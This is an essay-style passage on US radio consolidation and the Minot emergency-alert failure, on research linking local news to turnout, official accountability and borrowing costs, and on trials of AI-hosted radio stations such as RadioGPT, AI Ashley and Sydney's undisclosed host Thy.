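Clear Channel owned six of the city's eight commercial stations. Jack Shafer found in Slate in 2007 that some newspapers had credited it with all of them because they overlooked a Christian broadcaster with two stations. One of the six, KCJB, was the designated emergency station. It had one person on duty, and nobody answered calls from the police. The designated television station had no overnight crew, so the police called its news director at home. At 2:38, an hour after the derailment, officials sounded the sirens, interrupted cable television and sent an announcement to radio stations. The Nation reported that the first radio warning went out after nearly ninety minutes. Jennifer Johnson, who lived about two blocks from the derailment, tried every station in town for an hour and heard only music.

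The accident killed one man and injured 333 other people. He had driven into the cloud with his wife soon after the derailment, crashed into a house across the street and collapsed outside it. A neighbour reported him on the ground at 2:06. The derailment had cut power to his neighbourhood, so a radio warning could have saved him only if it had come within minutes and he had heard it in his truck or on a battery-powered set.

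The warning should not have depended on anyone at KCJB, because the Emergency Alert System lets officials send a signal that makes a station's equipment interrupt its programme automatically. The signal failed that night, and the two sides disagree about why. Mays wrote to a senator in 2003 that a government contractor had installed the system incorrectly and that the police had changed their frequency without telling the station. Lieutenant Fred Debowey, the local 911 coordinator, told The Nation that both sides were at fault, because the station's receiver was on the wrong frequency and his own staff had not realised that their equipment had lost power and needed reprogramming. He also said that Clear Channel had resisted on-air tests, which can interrupt adverts.

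Jay Meyers, formerly the Clear Channel executive responsible for Minot, says in RBR's *The truth about Minot* that the police had never installed their alert equipment. This is hard to reconcile with Mays's letter or with Debowey's statement that an off-air test had succeeded days earlier. Meyers also says that the police had outdated phone numbers and called a switchboard that nobody answered at night. The Nation reports instead that residents' calls had jammed the lines. City officials told the North Dakota Legislative Council (2003) that nobody at the broadcasters was available to take their calls and that the alert system had "failed miserably".

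The Center for Public Integrity noted that the accident became a rallying cry for opponents of consolidation. In the industry's defense, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that local responders were at least as much to blame as the stations. Radio World's *Reconsidering Minot and EAS* blames both sides and points out that the police could have asked the National Weather Service to trigger the alert but did not know they could. It also argues that alert equipment works as well in an automated station as in a staffed one.

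Yet the article's own comparisons support keeping staff. After a train explosion near Texarkana, Arkansas, at 5 a.m. one day in 2005, nobody activated the alert system, but KKYR, a Clear Channel station staffed around the clock, was broadcasting information from the police within 15 minutes of the first reports. When a derailment released chlorine at Macdona, Texas, in 2004, radio newsrooms in nearby San Antonio learned of it from police scanners.

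A full staff at KCJB would not have repaired the police equipment. Thin staffing better explains why six stations kept playing music while their listeners were calling in. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg, who investigated the accident for a book, says Clear Channel never explained why none of its stations gave an early warning, and Shafer, who otherwise criticizes the popular account, concedes the point. Peter DiCola reported in HuffPost that the six stations had four owners in 1995. Separate owners might have done better because the police would have had more newsrooms to try, but nobody has shown that any of those owners kept staff overnight.

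Minot's police were later able to send alerts to radio and television directly from their dispatch centre. In 2005, Debowey said he still could not immediately reach anyone at Clear Channel late at night.

### What a night host costs

A host who works from midnight to six every night is on air for about 2,190 hours a year. That costs about $26,000 before payroll taxes at $12 an hour, the wage iHeart paid one of the Columbus, Ohio, hosts it laid off in 2020. Each independent station in the earlier example made $150,000 a year, so a night host would take more than a sixth of the profit and bring in little advertising while most listeners were asleep. Many real stations had no profit to spend. Mays told the Senate that half of US stations were losing money in the early 1990s, and that stations often cut news and local programmes to survive. For a station in that position, the alternative to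 automating the night may be going off the air, which would also leave it unable to warn anyone.

Clear Channel also argued that voice-tracking brought big-city talent to small towns, according to The Hook's *Spinning trouble*. Brad Eure, who ran a competing local company, objected that it left new hosts with few ways into the business. The trade journalist Katy Bachman said in WNYC Studios' *A Clearer Channel* that most voice-tracking was regional. If so, some of the hosts may have known the area.

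The argument that stations can't afford live hosts is strongest for small stations at night. But stations in Atlanta, one of the country's larger radio markets, were also using voice-tracking, and the 2020 layoffs included the morning host of WYYY in Syracuse, as Radio World reported. Mornings usually bring a station its largest audience and highest advertising rates, so it is hard to defend cutting a morning host as the only way to stay on the air.

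## What happens to civic life when local news is lost

Local news can affect a town's public life in three ways. Voters learn from it who is standing for the council and how the current members have voted. It restrains officials, who may spend money more carefully if a reporter is likely to ask for the receipts. And it keeps people's attention on the town, so that they discuss local matters, such as the swimming pool, as well as national politics.

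Local news informs voters, gets residents talking about local issues, and restrains officials. A town could lose one of these functions and keep the others. A short summary of the council's minutes may be enough to inform voters, and a radio host who has never attended a meeting can still get listeners talking about the town pool. Restraining officials requires someone to request records and publish what they contain. That restraint also benefits residents who never read the coverage, because a council that fears exposure is likely to spend tax money more carefully.

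### Why a closure proves little by itself

A simple comparison of towns with and without newspapers can't show whether losing a paper reduces voter turnout. Suppose a factory shuts, young families move away, the local paper loses its advertisers and closes, and turnout falls at the next election. The loss of the paper may have reduced turnout, or the loss of the factory may have caused both the paper's closure and the lower turnout. Falling interest in local politics can also hurt a paper, since people who no longer follow the council have less reason to buy a paper that covers it.

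Researchers have randomly assigned free newspaper subscriptions but not newspaper closures, and the subscription experiments measure only how a newspaper affects the people who receive it. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2009), in *Do Newspapers Matter?*, point out that a newspaper can also affect people who never read it, because readers pass on its stories and politicians behave differently when it might write about them. The better studies therefore look for places where coverage changed for reasons that had little to do with local politics.

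### Informing voters

In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011) traced English-language daily newspapers in the United States from 1869 to 2004. They compared turnout in counties that gained or lost a paper with turnout in other counties in the same state and year. Between 1869 and 1928, their main study period, one more paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. A county's first paper raised it by 1.0 percentage point, and additional papers had much smaller effects. The first paper also increased the share of eligible voters who read any paper by 25 percentage points, so reading a paper apparently made a person about four percentage points more likely to vote.

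Population growth is unlikely to explain the result, even though newspapers open where the population is growing. Newcomers vote less than long-standing residents, so growth should make a newspaper's effect on turnout look smaller. Gentzkow and colleagues also found that turnout jumped when a paper opened and not in the years before. They found no significant effect on turnout from trade and financial papers, which respond to the same economic conditions but carry little political news.

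The effect on presidential elections did not last. It was an estimated 0.8 points before radio and almost exactly zero in the television era. Newspapers may have continued to raise turnout in congressional elections, which television covered less, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. If they did, newspapers matter most in elections that no other source covers, which usually include council elections.

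The closure of the Cincinnati Post allows a more recent test. In 1977, the Post and its rival, the Cincinnati Enquirer, agreed to combine their business operations until 31 December 2007, and the Post published its last edition on that day. The Enquirer's owner had announced in 2004 that it would not renew the agreement, so a local slump in 2007 can't explain when the Post closed.

Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido studied 48 municipalities in northern Kentucky, where the Post had published more than 80% of the local stories that ran in either the Post or the Enquirer. They compared towns that had relied almost entirely on the Post with towns where the Enquirer had supplied more of the coverage. In the estimates that give larger towns more weight, voters, candidates and campaign spending fell after the Post closed in the towns that had relied on it most, relative to the other towns, and incumbents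 won more often. A town that had got nine percentage points more of its coverage from the Post, a typical difference, lost between 1% and 8% more of its voters.

These results are fragile, as Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido acknowledge. Forty-eight towns are too few for precise estimates, and if every town counts equally, the findings on incumbents and on the number of candidates change sign. A later version of the study, with elections up to 2010, found that turnout was still depressed nearly three years after the closure but that the other effects had faded. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (Clement, 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, quotes a figure from that version, a fall of 59% to 92% in the number of voters. The figure compares a town that got all its coverage from the Post with a town that got none from it. This extrapolates far beyond the sample, in which the Post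 published at least 55% of the stories about every town in 2004.

Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel (2009), in *Media Markets and Localism*, measured what happens when a community gains local news. The number of US metropolitan areas with Spanish-language local television news rose from 14 in 1994 to 25 in 2002. In an early draft, they estimated that these broadcasts raised Hispanic turnout by about five percentage points in non-presidential election years, and the published abstract gives a range of five to ten. Turnout among other residents did not change, so a general rise in local political interest is unlikely to explain the increase. Hispanic turnout did not rise significantly in presidential years, when national media supply most of the information voters want.

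Hispanic viewers in these markets watched fewer half-hours of local news than those elsewhere, because the Spanish-language stations offered so little of it. The draft suggests that the content mattered more than the amount. In the 2004 campaign, 31% of election stories on Spanish-language stations discussed Latino issues, compared with 2.5% on English-language stations.

One result in the same draft does not fit this account well. In a separate survey of about 25,000 registered Hispanic voters, those in markets with Spanish-language news were no more likely to say they voted than those elsewhere. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel take this as a sign that broadcasters had not simply chosen places where Hispanic residents were already interested in politics. It could equally suggest that the news had little effect on people who had already registered.

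### Restraining officials

Bell, a suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 residents, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. In July 2010, reporters from the Los Angeles Times found that the town manager, Robert Rizzo, was earning $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 when the town hired him in 1993. Prosecutors charged eight officials with stealing $5.5 million. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, retell the case and quote a local activist who said residents had tried and failed to interest the media. Nobody can know whether the old paper would have caught Rizzo earlier, and we can't tell from one scandal how officials behave in general.

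*Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) compares officials who face more scrutiny with those who face less, using the mismatch between newspaper markets and congressional districts. Newspapers sell around the cities where they are based, while state authorities draw districts for political and legal reasons, so the boundaries often don't match. A newspaper with nearly all its readers in one district has good reason to follow that district's representative, but one whose readers live in ten districts can give each representative only a little space.

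To measure the fit, Snyder and Strömberg multiplied each newspaper's share of sales in a district by the share of its readers who live there, and added the results. Suppose one paper has 60% of the sales in a district and half its readers there, and another has the remaining 40% and a tenth of its readers there. The score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An increase in fit from 0 to 1 made voters about 28 percentage points more likely to name a candidate for the House of Representatives, roughly the difference between people with only a grade school education and people with some college. Representatives from districts with the best fit testified at congressional hearings, often to ask for local projects, 46% more often than those from districts with the worst fit. They also voted with their party less often, and federal spending per resident was about 10% higher.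 There was only weak evidence that they chose committees more useful to their districts.

Few places move from one end of the scale to the other. When states redrew their districts in 1992, the average county's score changed by 0.1. A change of that size implies a rise of about three percentage points in the share of voters who can name a candidate, and about $27 more in annual federal spending per resident, on a base of $2,700. Snyder and Strömberg's stricter test, which follows the same counties as district lines move, puts the spending increase at only $8 to $14, and that result is marginally significant. Extra federal money is also a doubtful measure of good government, since taxpayers elsewhere supply most of it.

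To test whether the score reflected a general interest in politics, they checked whether it predicted knowledge of senators or of which party controlled Congress, and it did not. They also found that a good fit between television markets and districts did not improve voters' ability to name a candidate. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2022), in *Television Market Size and Political Accountability in the US House of Representatives*, later reached a different conclusion. They found more coverage and better-informed voters in smaller television markets, where stations have fewer representatives to cover, but only partial evidence of a link to representatives' own conduct.

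Local officials get much less attention than members of Congress, so coverage might matter more for them, or there might be too little of it to matter at all. Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the same method to 98 state legislative chambers between 2000 and 2022. The Journal Sentinel has 81% of newspaper sales in Milwaukee, but only 6% of its readers live there because it sells all over Wisconsin. The Wisconsin State Journal has the same share of sales in Madison, but 24% of its readers live in the city, so Madison's legislators can expect more coverage. Myers confirmed this pattern with nearly a million articles from 272 newspapers.

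Only 10% of people in a 2018 survey could name their state legislator. A typical improvement in the fit between papers and districts, 0.19 on the scale, raised this by 2.9 percentage points and increased moderate candidates' electoral advantage over more extreme ones by 16%. Legislators with more coverage sponsored more bills, missed fewer votes and took positions closer to those of their district's median voter. Well-covered districts may differ in some way that Myers did not measure, but the fit score again did not predict general political knowledge. The study compares districts with more and less coverage, all served by at least two newspapers, so it does not directly show what happens when the only paper closes.

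These studies disagree about whether local coverage helps incumbents. In Cincinnati's suburbs, losing a newspaper seemed to help them. Myers found that more coverage helps them, and *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) reports that new newspapers in Italian cities made mayors more likely to win re-election. Gentzkow and colleagues found no clear effect. Coverage makes an officeholder's name familiar but also publicises his failures, so its effect on re-election may depend on how well he has done the job. A rise in the re-election rate is therefore poor evidence that accountability has improved or declined. In Italy, the new papers also raised turnout and made city governments more efficient, which suggests that voters may have been rewarding better mayors.

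### What a closure costs a borrower

Gao and colleagues studied 204 newspaper closures between 1996 and 2015, looking for the effects of weaker oversight in the bond market. US towns, counties and school districts borrow by selling municipal bonds, mostly to local investors, who demand a higher yield (effectively a higher interest rate) if they expect waste or can't tell how well officials manage money. Starting three years after a closure, yields on newly issued bonds were 0.055 percentage points higher than they would otherwise have been. For revenue bonds, which the borrower repays from the income of a particular project, the rise was 0.106 percentage points.

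Suppose the council decides to rebuild the swimming pool and borrows $10 million, to be repaid in full after ten years.

| Loan | Rise in yield | Extra interest a year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, average bond | 5.5 basis points | $5,500 | $55,000 |
| $10 million, revenue bond repaid from pool admissions | 10.6 basis points | $10,600 | $106,000 |
| $65 million, average bond | 5.5 basis points | $35,750 | $357,500 |
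| $65 million, rounded figure | 10 basis points | $65,000 | $650,000 |

The last row reproduces the study's headline figure of $650,000 per issue. That figure assumes an issue of $65 million, the sample average, and a rise of ten basis points, which is close to the estimate for revenue bonds and nearly twice the estimate for all bonds. The cost to a small town is modest. With a rise of 5.5 basis points, local governments would have to issue about $109 million of new debt before the extra interest matched the $60,000 annual cost of a journalist in the eight-station example.

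Economic decline could both close a newspaper and make lenders nervous, so Gao and colleagues compared each affected county with a neighbour of similar population that had its own paper, since a regional slump should hurt both. Municipal bond yields rose by 7.3 basis points more in the counties with closures. They also estimated the effect using the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that reached different parts of the country at different times and took revenue from local papers. Its arrival made a closure about ten percentage points more likely, and the closures it caused raised yields by four to six basis points. But Craigslist probably also led surviving papers to dismiss reporters, so this second estimate may include some of the damage done by those cuts.

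"Closure" here includes papers that only cut back to fewer than four days a week. They make up 152 of the 296 papers that dropped out of the data, though the main result holds without such cases. Coverage also fell before papers closed. The papers that disappeared had published about 150 articles a year on local government budgets, but only about 130 in the year before the closure. A comparison of borrowing costs before and after a paper closes will miss any harm from the earlier cuts in coverage.

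Yields may have risen simply because lenders had less information, so the rise doesn't prove that officials became careless. Gao and colleagues did find some direct signs of change in government. After a closure, counties had about four more public employees per 1,000 residents, collected $85 more in tax per person and ran deficits that were $53 per person larger. Local governments also chose more expensive ways of selling and refinancing their bonds. The costlier bond sales look like waste, but the additional employees may have provided services that residents wanted.

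### Companies behave differently too

Local papers may be weak watchdogs over business because they depend on it for advertising. Gao and colleagues mention research on the chemical company DuPont, which found that local media played down the company's emissions of a toxic chemical because it was by far the area's largest employer. If most papers behaved like that, their closure would make no difference to companies.

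*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examined 26,450 violations of federal law, including unsafe workplaces, pollution and fraud, at 10,647 plants, shops, offices and other sites of listed companies between 2000 and 2017. In the three years after a local newspaper closed, the number of violations at nearby sites rose by 1.1% and the penalties by 15.2%, which suggests that the severity of offences increased much more than their number.

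Heese and colleagues compared each site with sites in places where no paper had closed, including others owned by the same company, which removes the effect of company-wide policy changes. The increase in violations was concentrated at the companies that the press had covered most, whereas a local recession or a lax regional inspector should have affected obscure companies as well. The data contain only violations that federal agencies detected and punished. If newspapers also help agencies find offences, some of the additional violations went unnoticed and the true increase is larger.

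The increase was also concentrated in counties with a single newspaper. Gao and colleagues report a similar pattern for bonds, with a rise of 10.3 basis points where there were few newspapers and no significant change where there were many. These findings, along with the large effect of a county's first paper on turnout, suggest that losing the last outlet causes most of the harm. The number of news deserts may therefore be a better guide to civic damage than the total number of closures. But Drago and colleagues found that in Italian cities, second and later papers mattered too. In France, by contrast, additional papers competing for the same readers sometimes led to less serious news and lower turnout.

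### Keeping attention on local affairs

Many people who lose their local paper turn to national television and websites, which present politics mostly as a contest between two parties, and they may come to judge local candidates by party alone. One sign of this is a decline in split-ticket voting, where someone backs one party's candidate for president and the other's for a different office.

In *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (2018), Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway compared presidential and Senate votes in counties that had lost a newspaper with those in similar counties that had not. They estimated that closures reduced split-ticket voting by about 1.9%. The effect is small, and the method is weaker than methods that use a fixed closing date or a district boundary. Matching makes counties alike only in characteristics that researchers can measure, and a county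 that was already becoming more partisan may have had less demand for a local paper. Split-ticket voting could also have fallen for a harmless reason if each party's candidates had become more alike.

Myers studied people who voted for president but left the state legislative race blank. On average 4% did so, and a typical increase in the fit between newspapers and districts reduced this by 0.6 percentage points. The same increase did not change how many people skipped the US Senate race, so better local coverage seems to have drawn voters specifically to the state legislative race.

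Television markets sometimes cross state lines. The Niskanen Center's *Can TV News Keep Politics Local* describes two Ohio counties where viewers get different political news as a result. Viewers in Van Wert get a lot of news about Indiana's politicians and little about their own, while viewers in Mercer get plenty about Ohio's. Across the country, people whose television stations cover their own state know more about their senators and governor. A Van Wert viewer may therefore watch as much local news as a Mercer viewer but learn less that helps her vote.

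Local coverage can also shrink at an outlet that stays open. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, in *Local News and National Politics* (2019), studied transcripts from hundreds of television stations, including several that Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner with conservative leanings, bought in 2017. Compared with other stations in the same markets, the stations Sinclair bought increased the share of their coverage about national politics by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, mostly in place of local politics. Their coverage also moved to the right. Their audiences fell slightly, so Sinclair was probably not just responding to local viewers' preferences. It could produce national segments once and distribute them to many stations, much as a radio group does with a voice-tracked show.

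This is good evidence that ownership can change what a station covers, because the stations that were sold changed their coverage within months while neighbouring stations did not. The study doesn't show how the loss of local political coverage affected viewers, their votes or the conduct of councils.

### The evidence on radio

Most of this research concerns newspapers, partly because researchers can search newspaper archives and find circulation figures for each county. Old radio broadcasts are seldom available in a form that computers can analyze. Snyder and Strömberg left radio out of their main analysis and wrote that little was known about it. In the surveys they used, from 1982 to 1994, a quarter of respondents said they had heard about their representative on the radio, while half had read about their representative in a newspaper or magazine.

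*Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004), by David Strömberg, examines relief money during the New Deal, the federal response to the Depression of the 1930s. State governors decided how to divide much of this money among counties, and counties where more households owned a radio received more. Each additional percentage point of households with a radio was associated with about 0.6% more relief spending per person. Voter turnout was also higher in counties with more radios. Richer or better-organised counties might have had both more radios and more influence, so Strömberg also used differences in reception that depended on woodland and on how well the ground conducted radio waves, which should not in themselves have affected governors' decisions.

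The study shows that radio can make politicians more attentive to people who were previously hard to reach, especially in the countryside. But it measures access to any radio station, at a time when many homes had no other daily source of news. A household that could receive only a distant city's station counted the same as one that listened to a reporter from its own county.

Stronger evidence on local stations comes from Brazil, where in 2003 the federal government began to choose municipalities by lottery and audit how they spent federal money. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, 2008) compared towns whose audit results came out before the 2004 municipal elections with towns whose results came out afterwards. Mayors found to be corrupt were less likely to win re-election if the results came out before the vote, and the difference was larger in towns with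 a local radio station.

The lottery rules out most other explanations for the effect of the audits. Radio stations were not assigned by lottery, so towns that had them may have differed in other ways, although the comparison is still between audited and not-yet-audited towns of the same kind. Federal auditors uncovered the corruption, and local radio only told people about it. A voice-tracked station with a two-minute bulletin might have done this nearly as well as a live one, provided someone had included the audit.

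No study described here isolates the effect of losing live local hosts, as US radio did after 1996. The Minot accident is a single case and concerns emergency warnings. No study in this literature tests whether people vote less or officials behave worse when a station replaces its morning host with a recording from another city.

### Could a synthetic outlet fill the gap?

None of these studies tests what happens when a synthetic outlet replaces a closed newspaper or local station. Nearly all their data predate ChatGPT, and the most recent, from Myers, end in 2022. The closest evidence is about older substitutes and is mostly discouraging. Gao and colleagues found that closures raised borrowing costs about as much in states with high internet use as in those with low use. They argue that online outlets in that period mainly passed on news that others had gathered. Even a human newsroom was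 an imperfect substitute in northern Kentucky. The Enquirer increased its coverage of the towns where the Post had been strongest, but elections there still seem to have become less competitive.

The research on Spanish-language television is more encouraging about AI. Hispanic viewers apparently responded to a small amount of news in their language that concerned them. Software that translated a reporter's account of a council meeting into Spanish might therefore raise turnout, if residents came across it and believed it. A site that filled its pages with generic articles under the town's name would be more like the television news in Van Wert.

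The effect on oversight depends largely on whether officials fear discovery by a reporter or the publicity that follows. Heese and colleagues mention both as reasons why companies might behave better near a newspaper, and the loss of either could explain the rise in violations. A synthetic outlet could publicise an audit or a court judgment, as the Brazilian stations did. It couldn't have uncovered Rizzo's salary by rewriting other outlets' stories, because none had reported it before the Los Angeles Times investigated.

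A proper test would compare places that gained a synthetic outlet after losing their newspaper with places that lost theirs and gained nothing. It would face the same difficulty as the research on closures, because operators choose where to launch. Operators seeking advertising revenue will prefer growing suburbs, and those with a political purpose will prefer places with close elections, where turnout is likely to rise anyway. Researchers would need an operator who chose towns for a reason unrelated to civic life, such as which domain names were available. They might also have to wait years for results, since Gao and colleagues measured borrowing costs only from the third year after a closure.

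## How AI-hosted radio works and how trials have gone

AI-hosted radio uses software both to decide what a host says and to produce the voice. A human host who voice-tracks a shift may be hundreds of miles from her listeners, but she still does both herself. Futuri Media, among the first to sell AI hosting as a product, launched RadioGPT in February 2023 with the promise that "now everyone can be live and local" (Venta, 2023, *Futuri Launches RadioGPT To Bring AI Created Audio To Radio*). Stations could use it for one shift or the whole day, with up to three synthetic hosts per shift. Alpha Media in the United States and Rogers Sports & Media in Canada agreed to test it. Phil Becker, Alpha's head of content, said he had enough faith in AI to let it write his quote for the announcement.

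### From a trending topic to a broadcast

RadioGPT uses a program called TopicPulse to scan Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and more than 250,000 other sources for subjects getting attention in a particular area. A language model, originally GPT-3, writes a script about them. A synthetic voice, either invented or cloned from one of the station's hosts, reads the script, and playout software airs the recording between songs.

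Suppose an angry parent posts that the council has closed the swimming pool, when it has only postponed the decision, and hundreds of people share the post. TopicPulse looks for topics that are getting attention, and the false post is getting far more than the council's minutes, which the clerk may not publish for a week. Daniel Anstandig, Futuri's chief executive, told the Reuters Institute that the software suppresses posts that look like spam or seem baseless, and that it lists credible sources for a topic so that newsrooms can judge it quickly. That helps a station with a newsroom, but if no reporter attended the meeting, there may be no credible source to list.

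The language model then writes the script from whatever the scan found. GPT-3 often invented details as well, and even a current model will probably repeat the mistake if it receives only the parent's post. A producer who reads the script before it goes to the voice software can catch the error if she knows what happened or calls the clerk.

Most mistakes in the synthetic voice are minor, such as a mispronounced street name, but a garbled phone number in a flood warning would be serious. Someone has to listen to the audio to catch these mistakes, because they don't appear in the script.

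Mistakes are harder to correct on an AI-hosted station than on a voice-tracked one, where a human host records segments in advance. Deleting the host's recording removes the mistake, but an AI system may scan the posts that contained it again an hour later and repeat it in a new script. Staff therefore also have to block the topic or supply the correct version.

The station decides whether anyone makes these checks. The Reuters Institute asked Anstandig how his software would handle something like the 2024 riots in Britain, when false stories spread widely on social media. He replied that "broadcasters are always ultimately responsible for what they place on the air". He is right about the law, but a station that bought the software because it has no night staff has nobody to check what it broadcasts overnight.

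A station could reduce the danger by connecting its synthetic host directly to official alerts and ignoring social media during emergencies. The host could then read a tornado warning within seconds, at any hour and in several languages, which an unstaffed studio cannot do. It would still depend on officials to send the alert, and in Minot the alert failed. A scan of social media might find residents' posts about a strange cloud before any official warning, but repeating them unchecked would be risky. In Minot, a synthetic host that repeated a neighbour's advice to drive away could have sent people into the ammonia.

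### A human host with an AI partner

The most cautious trials keep a human host on the air. In September 2025, Entravision, a US company with Spanish-language television and radio stations, introduced an AI character called Coyotec alongside the human host Geraldine "GeeGee" Guzman on a morning show on José 97.5 FM in Los Angeles. The company says Coyotec processes information quickly and spots trends, while Guzman supplies emotional intelligence and knowledge of the city. Guzman can also correct Coyotec's errors on air if she recognizes them.

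Entravision (2026) reported that the number of Hispanic men aged 25 to 54 who tuned in during the show's hours rose by 75% between March and April 2026, compared with 4% for the Hispanic market as a whole. However, Entravision also expanded the show in April, so the rise could reflect the longer schedule rather than Coyotec. The company gave no figures for women and didn't say how many listeners the percentages represent. Nielsen estimates audiences from a sample, so a single month's change in one demographic group can also be largely due to chance.

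On 3 August 2026 the pair began a version with more English on stations in Sacramento, Las Vegas, Modesto, Palm Springs and McAllen, Texas. Entravision calls this "localized radio". The four western stations carry the show from 10 a.m. to noon Pacific time, but McAllen carries it from 1 to 2 p.m. Central time, which is the second of those two hours. All five stations may therefore be airing the same programme, with a host from Los Angeles and an AI co-host, as stations have long done with syndicated shows.

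Entravision has since added an AI presenter to its news coverage too. LIA, short for Latina Inteligencia Artificial, appears alongside human anchors on a national streaming service to present weather, data and election results, according to the press release quoted in *AI news anchor and DJ are here* (McGuff, 2026). The release says LIA will "complement—not replace" journalists. A human anchor may well catch an absurd temperature but is less likely to notice that a county's vote count is wrong by a few hundred.

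### AI Ashley in Portland

Ashley Elzinga, known on air as Ashley Z, hosted mornings at a station in Traverse City, Michigan, and voice-tracked (prerecorded) the midday show on Live 95.5 in Portland, Oregon, so her Portland show was already neither live nor local. In June 2023 Live 95.5, an Alpha Media station, began using a clone of her voice, run on RadioGPT, for some of her Portland appearances. Alpha Media (2023) called the clone the first AI DJ on any radio station in the world and described it as "just as live, local, engaging, and entertaining" as Elzinga herself.

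The station controlled what the clone said. Its content director, Dylan Salisbury, told The Bend Bulletin that he was considering a setting in which AI Ashley "goes 'rogue'" and chooses her own material (*Portland radio station now has an AI DJ as a midday host*, 2023). He also promised listeners that the clone would always introduce itself as AI Ashley.

In *First Listen* (Ross, 2023), a radio critic compared the real Elzinga with her clone. In a recording from early June, Elzinga made four short remarks in just over an hour, all promoting contests or songs. The clone did much the same job less smoothly. It paused oddly in the middle of the station's phone number, and its second sentences often sounded strained, as if the speaker had run out of breath. On 21 June, the critic heard both in the same hour. The clone introduced a Dua Lipa song and mentioned the warm weather, while Elzinga talked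 about the missing submarine then in the news. Elzinga sounded more natural to him, though he admitted that he might have been hearing what he expected.

Since neither version presented any local news in the hours he described, the trial is weak evidence of how well the full system handles a council meeting. In a local television interview quoted by TheBlaze's *America's first AI DJ is Portland's 'AI Ashley'*, Elzinga suggested the clone could go on air when news broke and she was unavailable, such as when there was an active shooter in Portland. Early reports of shootings are often wrong about the number of attackers and where they are, so relying on a scan of trending posts would be especially risky then.

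Many of the reactions were negative, especially those from radio veterans, according to Jacobs Media, a radio consultancy. International Business Times' *Tune Into AI Broadcasts* reported that a former Canadian host accused the station of disrespecting the profession, and that others accused Elzinga of "killing her own career with compliance". But she had agreed to the arrangement, and Ross pointed out that she was replacing herself, not a salaried employee.

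Live 95.5 dropped AI Ashley in May 2025 and hired a human host, Tamara Dhia. The station gave no reason. Barrett Media's *Why Saying Goodbye to AI Ashley Is a Massive Win for Radio* (2025), an opinion column, speculates that listeners may have tired of the clone or that advertisers may have been reluctant to pay for its endorsements. The second guess is plausible, because local advertisers often pay hosts to recommend a restaurant or dentist they have supposedly tried. Ratings alone would be a poor test of what listeners thought of the clone, because music alone can hold a large audience. RadioInsight's *Fresh Listen Portland 11am* points out that Portland's sixth-ranked station at the time had never had hosts.

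### Thy, a host nobody announced

The Sydney station CADA broadcast a music show called Workdays with Thy from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. every weekday. The station's website had a photograph of a young Asian woman and didn't mention that Thy's voice was synthetic. The show had run for about six months when, in April 2025, the Sydney writer Stephanie Coombes questioned whether Thy existed.

In The Carpet's *Meet Thy*, Coombes describes how she checked whether the host Thy was a real person. Thy had no surname, biography or social media accounts, and staff Coombes spoke to had never heard of her. An image search found Thy's photograph only on company websites. Coombes then listened to archived shows and noticed that Thy said "old school" on two consecutive days, each time before a different musician's name. The two clips sounded identical when Coombes isolated them, and human speakers seldom repeat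 a phrase so exactly.

CADA's owner, Australian Radio Network (ARN), then confirmed that it had been testing AI tools with a staff member's voice. The voice software came from ElevenLabs. The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months* reports that an ARN project leader had boasted on LinkedIn that the experiment used "no mic, no studio, just code and vibes". Teresa Lim of the Australian Association of Voice Actors said that listeners "have been deceived". At the time, no Australian rule required stations to disclose AI voices. CADA kept Thy on the air after the exposure, according to Barrett Media.

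Thy probably went unnoticed for so long because she hardly spoke. Coombes listened to an entire Friday show without hearing her, and there was no sign of her in the archive for the previous two weeks. Before that, a rather mechanical voice had announced a few songs shortly before each hour. The show was mostly an automated playlist, which CADA could have run without inventing a host.

The invention also caused offence because of race. Coombes examined the line-ups of ARN's three main radio brands, which have nine stations between them, and found that Thy was the only host who did not appear to be white. Coombes estimated that a junior presenter in the same slot would have cost about A$35,000 a year.

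### Kraków replaces its presenters

OFF Radio Kraków, a small cultural station belonging to Poland's public broadcaster in the city, relaunched in October 2024 with three AI presenters, weeks after it had stopped working with about a dozen human contributors. The new presenters had names, ages and personalities. One was a 20-year-old expert on pop culture. Another talked about issues affecting gay and transgender people, where its lack of life experience was an obvious weakness. The station also aired an "interview" with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012.

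Mateusz Demski, one of the journalists who had lost their work, published an open letter and started a petition, which thousands of people signed. Marcin Pulit, who ran Radio Kraków, said that the station had not dismissed anyone because of AI and that its audience had been close to zero. He had planned to run the experiment for up to three months but ended it after about a week, saying it had already produced enough material for a debate.

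Kraków and Portland were both open about their AI presenters, but the Kraków trial ended quickly while the Portland trial lasted nearly two years. The most likely explanation is that listeners and journalists in Kraków could name the people who had gone. As a public broadcaster, the Kraków station also had to justify itself to taxpayers. There might have been little protest if Demski and his colleagues had left a year earlier for an unrelated reason, so the trial's quick end is weak evidence that audiences reject synthetic voices themselves.

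Software does all the presenting on Phoebe FM. A stream that launches without human presenters has none to dismiss, so there are no dismissals to petition against. Its owner still has to choose the music, pay the bills and find advertisers.

### Four radio stations run entirely by AI

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by letting them run real businesses, handed over those tasks too. It set up four internet radio stations and gave each to a different company's language model, with $20 to spend. It instructed each model to develop a radio personality and make a profit, and added that "as far as you know, you will broadcast forever".

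Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could use software tools as well as produce text. The agents bought songs, planned schedules, answered listeners' calls and replied to posts on X. They also searched the web for news, tracked their own finances and looked for sponsors. The stations had been running for about half a year when Andon Labs published *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* on 13 May 2026.

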